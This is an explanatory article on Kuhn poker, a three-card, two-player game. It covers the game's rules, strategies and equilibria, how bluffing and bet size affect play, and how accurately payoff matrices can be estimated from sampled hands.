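# Kuhn poker as a testbed for empirical game analysis

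## What are the rules of Kuhn poker, and what does each player know?

Kuhn poker is a card game for two players with a three-card deck. Each player holds one card, and only one bet is allowed. The American mathematician Harold Kuhn published the game in 1950 with a complete solution, meaning all the best ways to play either side. Researchers in game theory and machine learning still use it to test methods that learn to play, rank players or estimate how strategies fare against each other, because they can compare the output with the exact answer. Most larger games have no known exact answer.

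Empirical game-theoretic analysis estimates how well strategies perform. An analyst picks some strategies, has them play each other many times, records the average results in a table, and studies the table as if it were the game.

Kuhn (1925–2014) earned his doctorate at Princeton in 1950 with a dissertation on geometric group theory. He was already working on game theory with Albert Tucker and David Gale, and John Nash was a fellow student, according to Princeton University's *Harold Kuhn, Princeton mathematician who advanced game theory, dies at 88* (2014). Vohra (2015), writing for the Game Theory Society, credits Kuhn with inventing the form theorists still use to represent games with hidden information.

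In *A Simplified Two-Person Poker*, Kuhn argued that the obstacle to analyzing poker mathematically was the amount of computation, while others thought bluffing made such analysis impossible. Ordinary poker has 2,598,960 possible five-card hands. Kuhn's two-player game has only three possible hands and limited betting, which made it small enough for him to compute every optimal strategy. He thought it kept many of the essential characteristics of real poker, and it does still include bluffing.

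### The rules

The cards are a Jack, a Queen and a King, with the King highest. Both players put one chip, the ante, into the pot. The dealer gives each of them a card face down and lays the third aside unseen. The first player then either checks, which adds no chips to the pot, or bets one chip. If the first player bets, the second player can call by matching the chip, or fold and give up the pot. If the first player checks, the second player can also check, which ends the betting, or bet, in which case the first player must call or fold. Nobody can raise.

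Suppose the first player holds the Queen and the second player the Jack. The pot stands at 2, and the first player checks. The second player would lose a showdown, in which both players reveal their cards, but bets 1 as a bluff, bringing the pot to 3. The first player doesn't know whether the other card is a Jack or a King, and calls. The Queen wins the showdown and the pot of 4, half of which is the opponent's money, so the first player makes a profit of 2. Folding would have cost the first player the ante, and calling against a King would have cost 2.

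There are only five ways the betting can go.

| Betting | Ending | Result |
|---|---|---|
| check, check | showdown | higher card wins 1 |
| check, bet, fold | first player folds | second player wins 1 |
| check, bet, call | showdown | higher card wins 2 |
| bet, fold | second player folds | first player wins 1 |
| bet, call | showdown | higher card wins 2 |

Payoffs in Kuhn poker are net winnings. When a player folds, the winner collects a pot of 3 chips but gains only 1, because the other 2 were the winner's own. *From Natural Language to Extensive-Form Game Representations* (2025) gives both the pot and the net winnings in its statement of the rules.

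*Pgx* (Koyamada, Okano and colleagues, 2023), a collection of fast game simulators, calls the moves check, bet, call and fold. Kuhn used only two names, pass and bet, as does *VS-Bench* (2025), which tests how well AI models that take images as input play games. Under that convention, "pass" means check if there is no bet to answer and fold if there is one, and "bet" means call if there is already a bet.

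The dealer can hand out two of the three cards in six ways (for example, Jack to the first player and Queen to the second), each with probability 1/6. Any of five betting sequences can follow each deal, so there are 6 × 5 = 30 possible plays. Theorists usually draw the game as a tree, with the deal at the root, a branch for every move, and an ending for each play. Each deal leads to four decision points: the first player's opening move, the second player's response to a check, the second player's response to a bet, and the first player's response to a bet after checking. The tree therefore has 24 decision points.

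### What each player can tell apart

The players cannot see each other's cards, so they do not know which of the 24 decision points they are at. An information set is a group of decision points that the player to move cannot tell apart. Kuhn poker has twelve information sets, each defined by the player's own card and the betting so far.

| Who moves | Betting so far | Information sets |
|---|---|---|
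| First player | none | Jack, Queen, King |
| First player | check, bet | Jack, Queen, King |
| Second player | check | Jack, Queen, King |
| Second player | bet | Jack, Queen, King |

Each information set contains exactly two decision points, one for each card the opponent might have. *Foundations of extensive-form games* (Farina, 2024) gives the example of a first player with a Queen, who cannot tell the deal Queen–King from Queen–Jack. A player with the King will win any showdown and a player with the Jack will lose it, so only a player with the Queen is unsure who is ahead.

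The two points in an information set need not be equally likely. They are equally likely at the opening, because the deal is fair, but after some betting the odds depend on how the opponent plays. Suppose the first player checks with a Queen and the second player bets. If the second player always bets with a King and bets with a Jack one time in three, the odds are 3 to 1 that the second player holds the King. If the second player never bluffs, the first player's information set is the same, but the second player must hold the King.

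Farina also varies the rules to show how the information sets depend on what each player knows. If the dealer told the first player the second player's card, each of the first player's sets would split into two single points, because the first player would always know the exact state of the game. If the second player could not look at their own card, their six sets would merge into two, one after a check and one after a bet.

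In software, an information set is often just a short label. In OpenSpiel, DeepMind's library of games and learning algorithms, the label gives the player's own card as a number from 0 to 2, followed by p for each pass and b for each bet. In an example from the documentation, the first player has the Jack and passes, and the second has the Queen and bets. The labels are then "0pb" for the first player and "1pb" for the second, and differ only in the card.

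Both players have six information sets, but they act with different information. The first player opens knowing only their own card. If they check and the second player bets, they must act again, and that bet is the only new information they have. If they open with a bet, they do not act again. The second player acts exactly once, after seeing the first player's move. When both play optimally, the first player loses an average of 1/18 of a chip per hand.

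### How many plans there are

A pure strategy fixes one move at every information set. Each player has six information sets with two moves at each, so each has 2⁶ = 64 pure strategies. Some of the first player's strategies differ only in moves that never get played. For example, a strategy that opens by betting the King must also specify a move with the King after a check and a bet, a situation that never arises under that strategy.

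*Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* (2020) counts two plans as different in behaviour if, against some opponent, both reach a situation in which they make different moves. With each card, the first player can bet, check and then call, or check and then fold, which gives 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 different plans across the three cards. The second player's plan needs a response to both a check and a bet, because the first player decides which one occurs. That gives four plans per card and 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 in total, all of them different in behaviour.

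The 27 distinct plans do not appear equally often among the 64. The plan that bets with every card appears eight times, once for each way of filling in the answers it never uses, while a plan that always checks first appears once. An analyst who draws first-player plans at random from the 64 is therefore eight times as likely to pick the plan that always bets as any particular plan that always checks first.

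Kuhn already used the short count, which has 27 plans for the first player and 64 for the second, for a total of 1,728 pairs. The long count gives 4,096 pairs.

### Comparing the plans

A payoff matrix has a row for each first-player plan and a column for each second-player plan. Each cell holds the first player's average winnings over the six possible deals. One number is enough because the game is zero-sum, so the second player loses whatever the first player wins.

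A corner of the matrix shows how this works. Take two plans for the first player.

- **Cautious** bets with the King, and checks and then folds with the other two cards.
- **Trapper** bets with the Jack as a bluff, and checks and then calls with the Queen and the King.

And three for the second player.

- **Tight** bets or calls with the King, and otherwise checks or folds.
- **Bluffer** does the same, except that it also bets with the Jack after a check.
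- **Sceptic** is Tight plus a call with the Queen.

When Cautious meets Bluffer, the first player wins 1 in the two deals where they hold the King, because the second player folds to the bet. The first player loses 1 in the other four deals, including Queen against Jack, where they fold the better card to a bluff. The total is −2 over six deals, or −1/3 per hand. The same calculation gives the values in the other cells.

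| | Tight | Bluffer | Sceptic |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Cautious** | 0 | −1/3 | +1/6 |
| **Trapper** | 0 | +1/3 | −1/2 |

A best response is a strategy that wins the most against a given opponent strategy. In Kuhn poker, it can be found card by card. Against Bluffer, a first player with the Jack does best to bet, because Bluffer folds the Queen and calls only with the King. Betting wins 1 against the Queen and loses 2 against the King, while checking and folding to a bet loses 1 against either card. With the Queen, checking and calling breaks even, because it wins 2 when Bluffer bluffs with the Jack and loses 2 against the King. With the King, checking and calling wins 2 against the Jack and 1 against the Queen, for a total of 3, compared with 2 for betting. These choices make up the strategy Trapper, which earns 1/3 per hand against Bluffer. None of the other 26 plans earns more.

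A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one per player, in which no player can gain by changing only their own strategy. If u(x, y) is the first player's average winnings when the first player uses x and the second uses y, then (x\*, y\*) is an equilibrium when u(x, y\*) ≤ u(x\*, y\*) ≤ u(x\*, y) for every alternative x and y. No pair in the table is an equilibrium, because the best responses form a cycle. Bluffer is a best response to Cautious, Trapper to Bluffer, Sceptic to Trapper, and Cautious to Sceptic.

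The full matrix also has no equilibrium in pure strategies. Each cell is a multiple of 1/6 because it averages whole-chip payoffs over six deals, but the first player's average payoff at any equilibrium is −1/18, which is not a multiple of 1/6.

So good play has to involve chance. A player using a mixed strategy picks a whole plan at random before the deal, while a player using a behaviour strategy randomises at each information set as it comes up. *OpenSpiel* (Lanctot, Lockhart and colleagues, 2019) and most of the machine-learning literature call a behaviour strategy a policy. For example, a second player uses a mixed strategy by tossing a coin to choose between Tight and a plan that adds both the Jack bluff and the Queen call. This is equivalent to the behaviour strategy of bluffing with the Jack half the time and calling with the Queen half the time. The coin links the bluff to the call,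 but no opponent could profit from that because a player never holds both cards in the same hand.

For the first player, the translation must account for how often they check. Suppose that with the Queen they bet half the time, check and call a quarter of the time, and check and fold a quarter of the time. Their probability of calling a bet after checking is then 1/2, not 1/4, because they face that decision only when they have checked, which they do half the time.

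Kuhn's theorem (1953) applies to games in which players never forget what they did or learned. In these games, every mixed strategy has a behaviour strategy that produces the same probabilities for how the game ends, and the reverse also holds. Any way of playing the first seat in Kuhn poker can therefore be described with six numbers, instead of the 26 needed for a mixture over 27 plans.

Exploitability measures how far a pair of strategies is from equilibrium, through what each player could gain by switching to a best response. For Cautious against Bluffer, the first player could go from −1/3 to +1/3, a gain of 2/3. The second player is already playing a best response and could gain nothing. Authors turn these two gains into one number in different ways. Lanctot and colleagues call the sum NashConv, here 2/3, and reserve "exploitability" for the average, here 1/3. *Domain-Independent Game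 Abstraction using Word Embedding Techniques* (2026) also averages, with the formula

exploitability of (x, y) = ½ · [max over x′ of u(x′, y) − min over y′ of u(x, y′)].

*Empirical Game Theoretic Analysis*, a survey by Wellman, Tuyls and Greenwald (2024), defines regret as the larger of the two gains, which is again 2/3. All three measures are zero at an equilibrium and only there, but the same pair of players can score 0.1 in one paper and 0.2 in another.

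An empirical game is a payoff matrix for a chosen set of strategies, filled in from simulated play. *Ranking Joint Policies in Dynamic Games using Evolutionary Dynamics* (2025) also calls it a "meta-game", and calls the game the players are actually playing the underlying game. Wellman and colleagues stress that the empirical game can differ from the underlying game. The average payoffs contain simulation noise, and the chosen strategies are usually a small part of what the underlying game allows.

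The small table shows how much the choice of strategies can matter, even without noise. If the Sceptic column is removed, Trapper against Tight becomes an equilibrium, because the second player would lose by switching to Bluffer and the first player can't get more than 0. An analyst with only the remaining four plans would conclude that the game is even and that Trapper is safe. But in the full game, the second player can call with the Queen and win half a chip per hand against Trapper.

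## How should the game be played, and why does the first player lose?

The full payoff matrix has 27 rows and 64 columns, but most of the plans in it include at least one plainly bad move. Kuhn removed those plans first, which left a game small enough to solve by hand. His solution shows why good players bluff and why the first player loses an average of 1/18 of a chip per hand.

### Removing the bad moves

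One plan dominates another if it does at least as well against every plan the opponent might use and better against at least one. Players can drop a dominated plan without lowering the result they can guarantee.

Some moves can be ruled out immediately. A player with the Jack should never call a bet, because the Jack loses every showdown and calling turns a loss of 1 into a loss of 2. A player with the King should never fold. After a check, the second player should always bet the King, because checking wins exactly 1 while betting wins 1 or 2. This leaves the first player with 12 plans and the second player with 8.

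Betting with the Queen is now pointless. If the first player bets, they win 1 chip from a Jack, which folds, and lose 2 to a King, which calls. If they check and then call a bet, they still lose 2 to a King, but they win 1 from a Jack that checks and 2 from a Jack that bluffs. A second player who bets the Queen after a check wins the same 1 chip from a Jack as in a showdown, but loses 2 instead of 1 to a King. Loriente and Diez (2023) also note in *Perfect Bayesian Equilibrium in Kuhn Poker* that once the Jack always folds to a bet and the King always calls, betting the Queen can increase a player's losses but never their winnings.

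Eight plans remain for the first player and four for the second. In the table below, "trap" means checking with the King and then calling. Each number is the first player's total payoff over the six deals, or six times the average.

| Jack | Queen | King | Second player: no bluff, fold Queen | No bluff, call with Queen | Bluff with Jack, fold Queen | Bluff with Jack, call with Queen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
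| check | fold | trap | 0 | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| check | fold | bet | 0 | 1 | −2 | −1 |
| check | call | trap | −1 | −1 | 1 | 1 |
| check | call | bet | −1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| bet | fold | trap | 1 | −2 | 0 | −3 |
| bet | fold | bet | 1 | −1 | −1 | −3 |
| bet | call | trap | 0 | −3 | 2 | −1 |
| bet | call | bet | 0 | −2 | 1 | −1 |

Cautious, from the small table earlier, is the second row here, and Trapper is the seventh.

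### The game in five probabilities

Kuhn could have stopped at the matrix, since it is enough to find the solutions. He got a much simpler picture by going back to the individual decisions. Only five of them are still open:

- j is the probability that the first player bets with a Jack.
- q is the probability that the first player calls with a Queen after checking and facing a bet.
- k is the probability that the first player bets at once with a King.
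- x is the probability that the second player bets with a Jack after a check.
- y is the probability that the second player calls a bet with a Queen.

The first player's average result in each deal follows from these. For example, the first player may have the Jack and the second player the Queen. If the first player checks, the second player also checks and the first player loses 1. If the first player bets, they gain 1 when the second player folds, with probability 1 − y, and lose 2 when the second player calls, with probability y. Since the first player bets with probability j, the average is −(1 − j) + j(1 − 3y), or −1 + j(2 − 3y). The other deals work the same way.

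| Deal (first player, second player) | First player's average result |
|---|---|
| Jack, Queen | −1 + j(2 − 3y) |
| Jack, King | −1 − j |
| Queen, Jack | 1 − x(2 − 3q) |
| Queen, King | −1 − q |
| King, Jack | 1 + x(1 − k) |
| King, Queen | 1 + ky |

The ones cancel when the six lines are added up, and what remains is six times the first player's average payoff:

6u = j − q − x + y(k − 3j) + x(3q − k)

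Setting the variables in this formula to zeros and ones reproduces every cell of the matrix. For example, for Trapper (j = q = 1, k = 0) against a second player who never bluffs but calls with the Queen (x = 0, y = 1), the formula gives 1 − 1 − 3 = −3.

### Finding the equilibria

Sorting the formula by the first player's probabilities shows what each of the first player's choices is worth:

6u = j(1 − 3y) + q(3x − 1) + k(y − x) − x

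If the second player sets x = y = 1/3, all three brackets are zero. The first player then gets a total of −1/3 over the six possible deals whatever they do, an average of −1/18 per hand.

No other choice does as well for the second player. If x is below 1/3, the first player can set j, q and k to zero and get −x, which is better than −1/3. If x is above 1/3, the first player can always call with the Queen and get 2x − 1, which is better than −1/3. So x has to be 1/3. With x at 1/3, the first player gains by bluffing with the Jack if y is below 1/3, and by betting the King if y is above 1/3.

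For the first player's side, sort the same formula by x and y:

6u = (j − q) + x(3q − k − 1) + y(k − 3j)

Against x = y = 1/3 the total is always −1/3. If either bracket were different from zero, the second player could move x or y a little in the right direction and push the total below −1/3. To guarantee −1/3, the first player must make both brackets zero:

j = k/3 and q = k/3 + 1/3, for any k from 0 to 1.

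The first player can bet the King with any probability k, as long as they bluff with the Jack with probability k/3 and call with the Queen with probability (1 + k)/3. If they always check the King (k = 0), they never bluff and they call with the Queen one time in three. If they always bet the King (k = 1), they bluff one time in three and call two times in three. Their average result against optimal play is −1/18 per hand in every case.

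The second player has two numbers to choose and must make three brackets zero, which is possible because one of the conditions, y = x, follows from the other two. The first player has three numbers to choose and only two brackets to make zero, so one number stays free. Kuhn noticed that this was odd. Games with a single optimal strategy are dense in the space of all games, meaning that an arbitrarily small change to any game's payoffs can produce one, yet the game he had simplified from real poker has many solutions.

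The first player has even more optimal strategies when they are counted as mixtures of whole plans. Kuhn listed twelve basic optimal mixtures of the first player's eight plans, and all the others are blends of these. Together, the optimal mixtures form a five-dimensional set. In actual play, though, the twelve give only seven different values of k. The second player has two basic mixtures. One puts equal weight on the plans earlier named Tight, Sceptic and Bluffer. The other plays Tight two times in three, and otherwise both bluffs with the Jack and calls with the Queen. Both give x = y = 1/3, so no opponent could tell them apart.

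The discarded plans were worse against some opponents but not all, so an optimal mixture might still have contained one of them. Kuhn ruled this out by testing them against optimal opponents. For example, a first player who checks a Jack and then calls loses 2 chips instead of 1 whenever the second player has the King. Opening with a bet on the Queen is a smaller mistake. Against the second player's optimal strategy, it loses an extra 1/3 of a chip in total over the two deals where the first player holds the Queen, or 1/18 of a chip per hand.

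Loriente and Diez fault Kuhn's method for leaving out beliefs, meaning the probabilities a player assigns to the cards the opponent might hold. They checked all 243 combinations of "never", "always" and "sometimes" for the five decisions and kept only those in which each player's beliefs fit the other's play. Three remained, corresponding to k = 0, k = 1 and all values in between. These are the equilibria Kuhn found, so including beliefs doesn't change the answer, at least for this game.

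### Choosing among the first player's solutions

Papers use different parameters to describe the family. *Computing Approximate Nash Equilibria and Robust Best-Responses Using Sampling* (2014) uses the probability of betting the King, as this report does. *AlphaExploitem* (2026), which trains poker agents to take advantage of weak opponents, uses the probability of bluffing with the Jack, which ranges only from 0 to 1/3. A value of 1/3 therefore means that the first player bets the King a third of the time in the 2014 paper, but always bets it in *AlphaExploitem*.

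Every strategy in the family earns the same amount unless the second player makes one of the discarded moves. The gains below are calculated from the six deals and are again totals across them.

| Second player's mistake | First player's extra winnings |
|---|---|
| Calls a bet with the Jack | k |
| Folds the King to a bet | k |
| Checks the King after a check | (1 + k)/3 |
| Bets the Queen after a check | 1 − k |

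Always betting the King does best against three of these mistakes but gains nothing from the fourth, because a first player who always bets the King never holds it after checking. *AlphaExploitem* uses this member of the family as its reference opponent. A trained second player could therefore bet the Queen after every check against this opponent without lowering its score. At the other end of the family, with k = 0, the first player always checks, so half of the second player's information sets never come up.

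An equilibrium opponent in the second seat is even less useful for telling the first player's plans apart. All eight surviving plans score exactly −1/18 against it, including the easily beaten Trapper.

Loriente and Diez calculated how small errors change the result. They start from the equilibrium with k = 1 and let the first player bluff and call too often, each by an amount σ. If the second player doesn't adjust, the first player still loses 1/18. If the second player notices, the best reply is to never bluff and always call with the Queen, which raises the first player's loss by σ/2. If instead the second player bluffs and calls too often by σ, the first player's best reply gains σ/3. However small σ is, the best reply switches to "always" or "never", because the equilibrium makes each player indifferent between actions and any error breaks that indifference.

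### Why bluffing pays

A player with the Queen who faces a bet must pay 1 chip to call for a pot of 3. Compared with folding, calling gains 3 chips if the opponent has the Jack and loses 1 if the opponent has the King, so it breaks even when the opponent bluffs once for every three bets with the King. This is why j = k/3, and why x = 1/3 in the second seat, where the player always bets with the King.

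At that rate, a player earns the same by bluffing as by checking. Bluffing benefits the player in hands where they hold the King, because the opponent can no longer safely fold the Queen.

The right to bluff is worth 1/9 of a chip per hand to the second player, even though no single bluff makes a profit on average. Suppose the rules forbade the second player to bet with a Jack after a check, so x = 0. The first player could then fold the Queen to every bet, always bet the King, and bluff with the Jack one time in three. The formula then gives 6u = 1/3 for any y, and the second player can hold the first player to that by keeping y at 1/3. The game would therefore be worth +1/18 to the first player instead of −1/18.

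That gain depends on the first player adjusting, because a first player who stays with an equilibrium strategy gets −1/18 whether or not the second player bluffs.

The first player, on the other hand, can give up bluffing without doing any worse. With k = 0 they never bet first, and they still lose only 1/18. But betting the King often without ever bluffing doesn't work, because the second player then folds every Queen and the King earns nothing extra by betting. Kuhn called checking with the King "underbidding" and pointed out that every solution for the first player mixes it with bluffing, except the two at the ends of the family.

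### Why acting first costs money

The first player's loss is easiest to see card by card. Here are the average winnings per hand for each card when both players use an equilibrium strategy.

| Card held | First player | Second player, if k = 0 | Second player, if k = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jack | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Queen | −1/3 | 0 | −1/3 |
| King | +7/6 | +7/6 | +3/2 |

When the first player always traps with the King (k = 0), the two players do equally well with a Jack and equally well with a King, so the whole difference comes from the Queen. When the second player has the Queen, the first player always checks, and the second player can check too and get a free showdown, winning against the Jack and losing against the King. When the first player has the Queen, checking doesn't guarantee a free showdown, because the second player can still bet and make the first player call or fold without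 knowing whether the bet is a bluff. If the first player bets the King more often, the second player's Queen starts to lose money too, but the second player's King gains exactly as much, because the first player also has to bluff and call more often.

Kuhn thought it plausible that the first player loses because of being "forced to take the initiative", but noted that the initiative seemed to be an advantage in one of John von Neumann's earlier poker models. Ferguson, Ferguson and Gawargy, in *Uniform(0,1) Two-Person Poker Models*, analyse a game that explains much of this difference. Each player's hand is a random number between 0 and 1, the ante is 1 and the bet is B. In von Neumann's version, the second player can't bet after a check, so the hands go straight to a showdown. The first player then wins B/((1 + B)(4 + B)) on average, which is 1/10 of a chip when B = 1. When the second player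 may bet after a check, the first player loses B²/((1 + B)(2 + B)²) on average. When B = 1, this loss is 1/18 of a chip, the same as in Kuhn's three-card game.

The result of the three-card game reverses in the same way. If a check by the first player led straight to a showdown, the first player would again bet every King, bluff with a third of the Jacks, and win 1/18 of a chip per hand. Moving first is therefore profitable when only the first player can bet, but it loses money when the opponent can bet after a check.

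Seeing the first player's action helps the second player only if they can respond with a useful move, which in Kuhn poker is the bet after a check. Loriente and Diez explain the second player's edge as an "information rent", the profit from seeing what the other player did before deciding. This can't be the full explanation, because in von Neumann's version the second player also sees whether the first player checked or bet, and still loses on average.

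### Changing the size of the bet

The bet in Kuhn poker is the same size as the ante. Kuhn also solved the game for an ante of a and a bet of b, though he gave the results without proof. The proof is short. The same moves drop out as before, and adding up the six deals gives

6u = j[(2a − b) − y(2a + b)] + q[x(2a + b) − b] + kb(y − x) − x(2a − b)

If b < 2a, the second player can make the first two brackets zero by choosing x = b/(2a + b) and y = (2a − b)/(2a + b). The rest of the analysis then depends on the sign of y − x.

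Kuhn poker has a family of solutions because its bet equals its ante (b = a), which makes betting and trapping with a King equally good for the first player. Betting the King earns an extra b when the second player calls with a Queen, which happens at rate y. Trapping earns an extra b when the second player bluffs with a Jack, which happens at rate x. When the bet is smaller than the ante, the second player calls with a Queen more often than they bluff with a Jack, so the first player should always bet the King. When the bet is larger than the ante, the second player bluffs with a Jack more often than they call with a Queen, so the first player should always trap.

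With k settled, the first player makes the second player indifferent by choosing j = kb/(2a + b) and q = (2a − b + kb)/(2a + b). The first player's average payoff is then

- −b²/(6(2a + b)) if b is less than a (k = 1);
- −b(2a − b)/(6(2a + b)) if b is between a and 2a (k = 0);
- 0 if b is 2a or more.

Both of the first two formulas give −a/18 at b = a. With an ante of 1, some examples are:

| Bet | j | q | k | x | y | First player's average |
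|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 1/5 | 4/5 | 1 | 1/5 | 3/5 | −1/60 |
| 1 | k/3 | (1 + k)/3 | 0 to 1 | 1/3 | 1/3 | −1/18 |
| 3/2 | 0 | 1/7 | 0 | 3/7 | 1/7 | −1/28 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 to 1/2 | 0 to x | 0 |

The first player's disadvantage is largest when the bet equals the ante, as it does in Kuhn poker.

The second player's edge disappears at b = 2a because bluffing is no longer profitable. A player who bluffs with the Jack gains 2a if the opponent folds a Queen and loses b if the opponent calls with a King. The two cards are equally likely if the opponent's play has revealed nothing, so once b reaches 2a, a bluff makes no profit even if every Queen folds. The first player can then check every card and fold the Queen to any bet, and neither player gains on average. At b = 2a this is the first player's only optimal strategy, while the second player has many.

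In the game of Ferguson and colleagues, where hands are numbers between 0 and 1, the second player's edge never disappears. It grows until the bet is 1 + √5 (about 3.2) times the ante, then shrinks slowly towards zero. That game also has more than one optimal strategy for the first player at every bet size, because the strongest hands always earn the same from betting and from trapping. So the tie at b = a and the sudden end of bluffing at b = 2a both come from having only three cards. These features matter when testing a method on Kuhn poker, because a method that copes badly with a whole line of equilibria would have an easier time if the bet were slightly larger or smaller.

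### More cards

Researchers have also studied the game with the same betting rules and a larger deck. *Computing Approximate Nash Equilibria and Robust Best-Responses Using Sampling* calls the N-card version One-Card Poker. Ganzfried (2021), in *Human strategic decision making in parametrized games*, gives formulas for an equilibrium with any deck of three or more cards. He has not proved them correct, but he checked them numerically for every deck from 3 to 500 cards and found that neither player could gain more than 10⁻¹⁴ by deviating. With three cards, the formulas give the equilibrium in Kuhn's family with k = 2/3, j = 2/9 and q = 5/9.

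As the deck grows, the equilibrium approaches the one for hands drawn between 0 and 1, with a bet equal to the ante.

| Decision | Three cards | Very many cards |
|---|---|---|
| First player opens | may bet the Jack or the King, checks the Queen | bets the worst 1/9 and the best 1/3 of hands |
| First player faces a bet after checking | folds the Jack, sometimes calls with the Queen, calls with the King | calls with all but the worst 1/3 |
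| Second player faces a bet | folds the Jack, calls with the Queen 1/3 of the time, calls with the King | calls with all but the worst 1/3 |
| Second player faces a check | bets the Jack 1/3 of the time, checks the Queen, bets the King | bets the worst 1/6 and the best 1/2 |

With a larger deck, players still bet their strongest hands and some of their weakest, and check in between. The ratio of bluffs to strong bets also stays at 1 to 3 in both seats (1/9 to 1/3, and 1/6 to 1/2), because the price of a call doesn't depend on the number of cards. Most of the randomness goes away. With three cards, a player has to randomize to bluff with the Jack a third of the time, while with a thousand cards they can always bluff with the worst cards and never with the rest.

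Koller and Pfeffer, in *Generating and Solving Imperfect Information Games*, count 3ⁿ plans for the first player and 4ⁿ for the second in a game with n cards. With eight cards, the payoff matrix has 6,561 rows and 65,536 columns, or about 430 million cells. They avoided the matrix by representing a strategy as probabilities over each player's own sequences of moves, which takes 4n + 1 numbers per player, or 33 with eight cards. Even for the largest decks they tried, solving the resulting equations took less than ten seconds, though setting them up took longer.

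In their eight-card solution, the first player bluffs fairly often with the lowest card, somewhat less often with the second lowest, and never with the middle cards. In Ganzfried's formulas for eight cards, the first player bluffs only with the lowest card, and does so three quarters of the time. Both can be right, since the first player has more than one optimal strategy in the three-card game and in the version where hands are numbers between 0 and 1.

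## How accurate is a payoff matrix estimated from sampled deals?

Some researchers have estimated the payoff matrix of Kuhn poker from sampled hands, as they would for a larger game, instead of computing it exactly from all six deals as Kuhn did. Comparing their estimates with the exact matrix shows how large the errors are.

### Two ways to fill in a cell

In *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops*, Czarnecki and colleagues used OpenSpiel to list all 64 pure strategies for each player, then played every first-player strategy against every second-player strategy for 100 hands. Each of the matrix's 4,096 cells is the average of 100 results, for a total of 409,600 hands. They then symmetrised the matrix and compared the game's structure with that of other games.

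The stated reason for sampling was that the deal is random. But pure strategies add no randomness of their own, so playing each of the six deals once gives the exact payoff for a pair of plans. The whole matrix takes 24,576 hands, about a seventeenth of the number sampled, or 10,368 without the duplicate first-player plans.

OpenSpiel has a function that lists every card a player could receive next, with its probability. For Kuhn poker, it lists three possible first cards with probability 1/3 each, then two possible second cards with probability 1/2 each.

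Kuhn needed even less work, because the result of a deal depends only on what each player plans to do with the card they hold and on whose card is higher. His scheme fits in a twelve-entry table, where ± means plus if the first player has the higher card and minus if not. Each column heading gives the second player's response to a check, then to a bet.

| First player's plan for the card | check, fold | check, call | bet, fold | bet, call |
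|---|---|---|---|---|
| check, then fold | ±1 | ±1 | −1 | −1 |
| check, then call | ±1 | ±1 | ±2 | ±2 |
| bet | +1 | ±2 | +1 | ±2 |

Every cell of the full matrix is an average of six numbers from this table.

Researchers who test equilibrium-finding algorithms usually start from the exact matrix. Cai, Farina and colleagues (2023), in *Last-Iterate Convergence Properties of Regret Matching Algorithms in Games*, used the 27 × 64 version and plotted each algorithm's distance from equilibrium, down to 10⁻¹⁰. *A Direct Second-Order Method for Solving Two-Player Zero-Sum Games* (2025) uses a matrix of the same size. An algorithm could reach the same precision on a sampled matrix, but it would be finding the equilibrium of a slightly different game.

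### One cell, worked through

In one example matchup, the first player uses Trapper, which means betting with a Jack, and checking and then calling with a Queen or a King. The second player bets with a Jack or a King after a check, and calls a bet with a Queen or a King.

| Deal (first player, second player) | Betting | First player's result |
|---|---|---|
| Jack, Queen | bet, call | −2 |
| Jack, King | bet, call | −2 |
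| Queen, Jack | check, bet, call | +2 |
| Queen, King | check, bet, call | −2 |
| King, Jack | check, bet, call | +2 |
| King, Queen | check, check | +1 |

The results add up to −1, so the exact value of the cell is −1/6.

Each sampled hand gives one of these six numbers with equal probability, and the estimate for this cell is the average over all sampled hands. The squares of the six numbers average 21/6 = 3.5. Subtracting the square of the mean, 1/36, gives a variance of about 3.47, and its square root, the standard deviation, is about 1.86. The standard error, which is the typical error of an average, is the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of hands. For 100 hands, it is 1.86/10, or about 0.19.

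Every exact value in the matrix is a multiple of 1/6 (about 0.17), so the typical error in this cell is larger than the gap between adjacent values. With 100 hands, rounding the estimate to the nearest sixth would give the exact value only about a third of the time.

| Hands played | Standard error | Chance that the nearest sixth is right | Chance that the estimate is zero or positive |
|---|---|---|---|
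| 100 | 0.19 | 35% | 19% |
| 400 | 0.09 | 63% | 4% |
| 1,000 | 0.06 | 84% | 0.2% |
| 1,900 | 0.04 | 95% | under 0.01% |

So nearly one time in five, 100 hands fail to show that Trapper loses this match-up.

This cell is noisier than most because 2 chips change hands in five of its six deals. The variance averages 1.86 over all 4,096 cells. At that variance, the standard error after 100 hands is 0.14, and rounding to the nearest sixth gives the true value a little less than half the time. The noise varies a lot from cell to cell. If the first player bets every card and the second player folds to every bet, every hand is worth +1 to the first player, so a single hand gives the true value. If the second player calls every bet instead, each hand is worth +2 or −2, and the standard deviation is 2, the highest in the matrix.

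### How many hands are enough

The figure of 1,900 hands depends on the cell's standard deviation, which an analyst usually doesn't know in advance. The standard tool in that case is Hoeffding's inequality (1963), which requires only that the hands be independent and the payoffs lie within a known range. Payoffs in Kuhn poker run from −2 to +2, so the range has width c = 4.

Suppose the analyst plays m hands and wants to know how likely the average is to be too high by ε or more. Let D be the sum of the m deviations from the true value, so the question is how likely D is to reach mε. For any positive number s, this happens exactly when e^(sD) reaches e^(smε). A positive quantity can reach a level t with probability at most its mean divided by t, so

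P(D ≥ mε) ≤ e^(−smε) · (mean of e^(sD)).

The hands are independent, so the mean of e^(sD) is a product of m equal factors, one per hand. Hoeffding proved that each factor is at most e^(s²c²/8), whatever the distribution of the payoffs. The bound is therefore e^(m(s²c²/8 − sε)). It is smallest when s = 4ε/c², where it equals e^(−2mε²/c²). Doubling it to include errors in the other direction gives

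P(error ≥ ε) ≤ 2e^(−2mε²/c²).

Setting the right-hand side equal to an acceptable failure probability δ and solving for m gives m = c² ln(2/δ)/(2ε²). To round correctly, the error must stay below half a step, so ε = 1/12. With δ = 0.05, m is 1,152 × ln 40, or about 4,250 hands for one cell. That is more than twice the 1,900 that the worked cell needs, because the bound uses only the range of the payoffs.

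An analyst usually wants all the cells to be accurate at once. The chance that at least one of N cells fails is at most the sum of their separate chances of failing, so 2/δ in the formula becomes 2N/δ. For 4,096 cells, each cell then needs about 13,800 hands, or about 57 million hands in total. Because N is inside the logarithm, 4,096 times as many cells need only about three times as many hands each. *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* used 100 hands per cell, for which the formula allows an error of up to 0.98 chips somewhere in the matrix.

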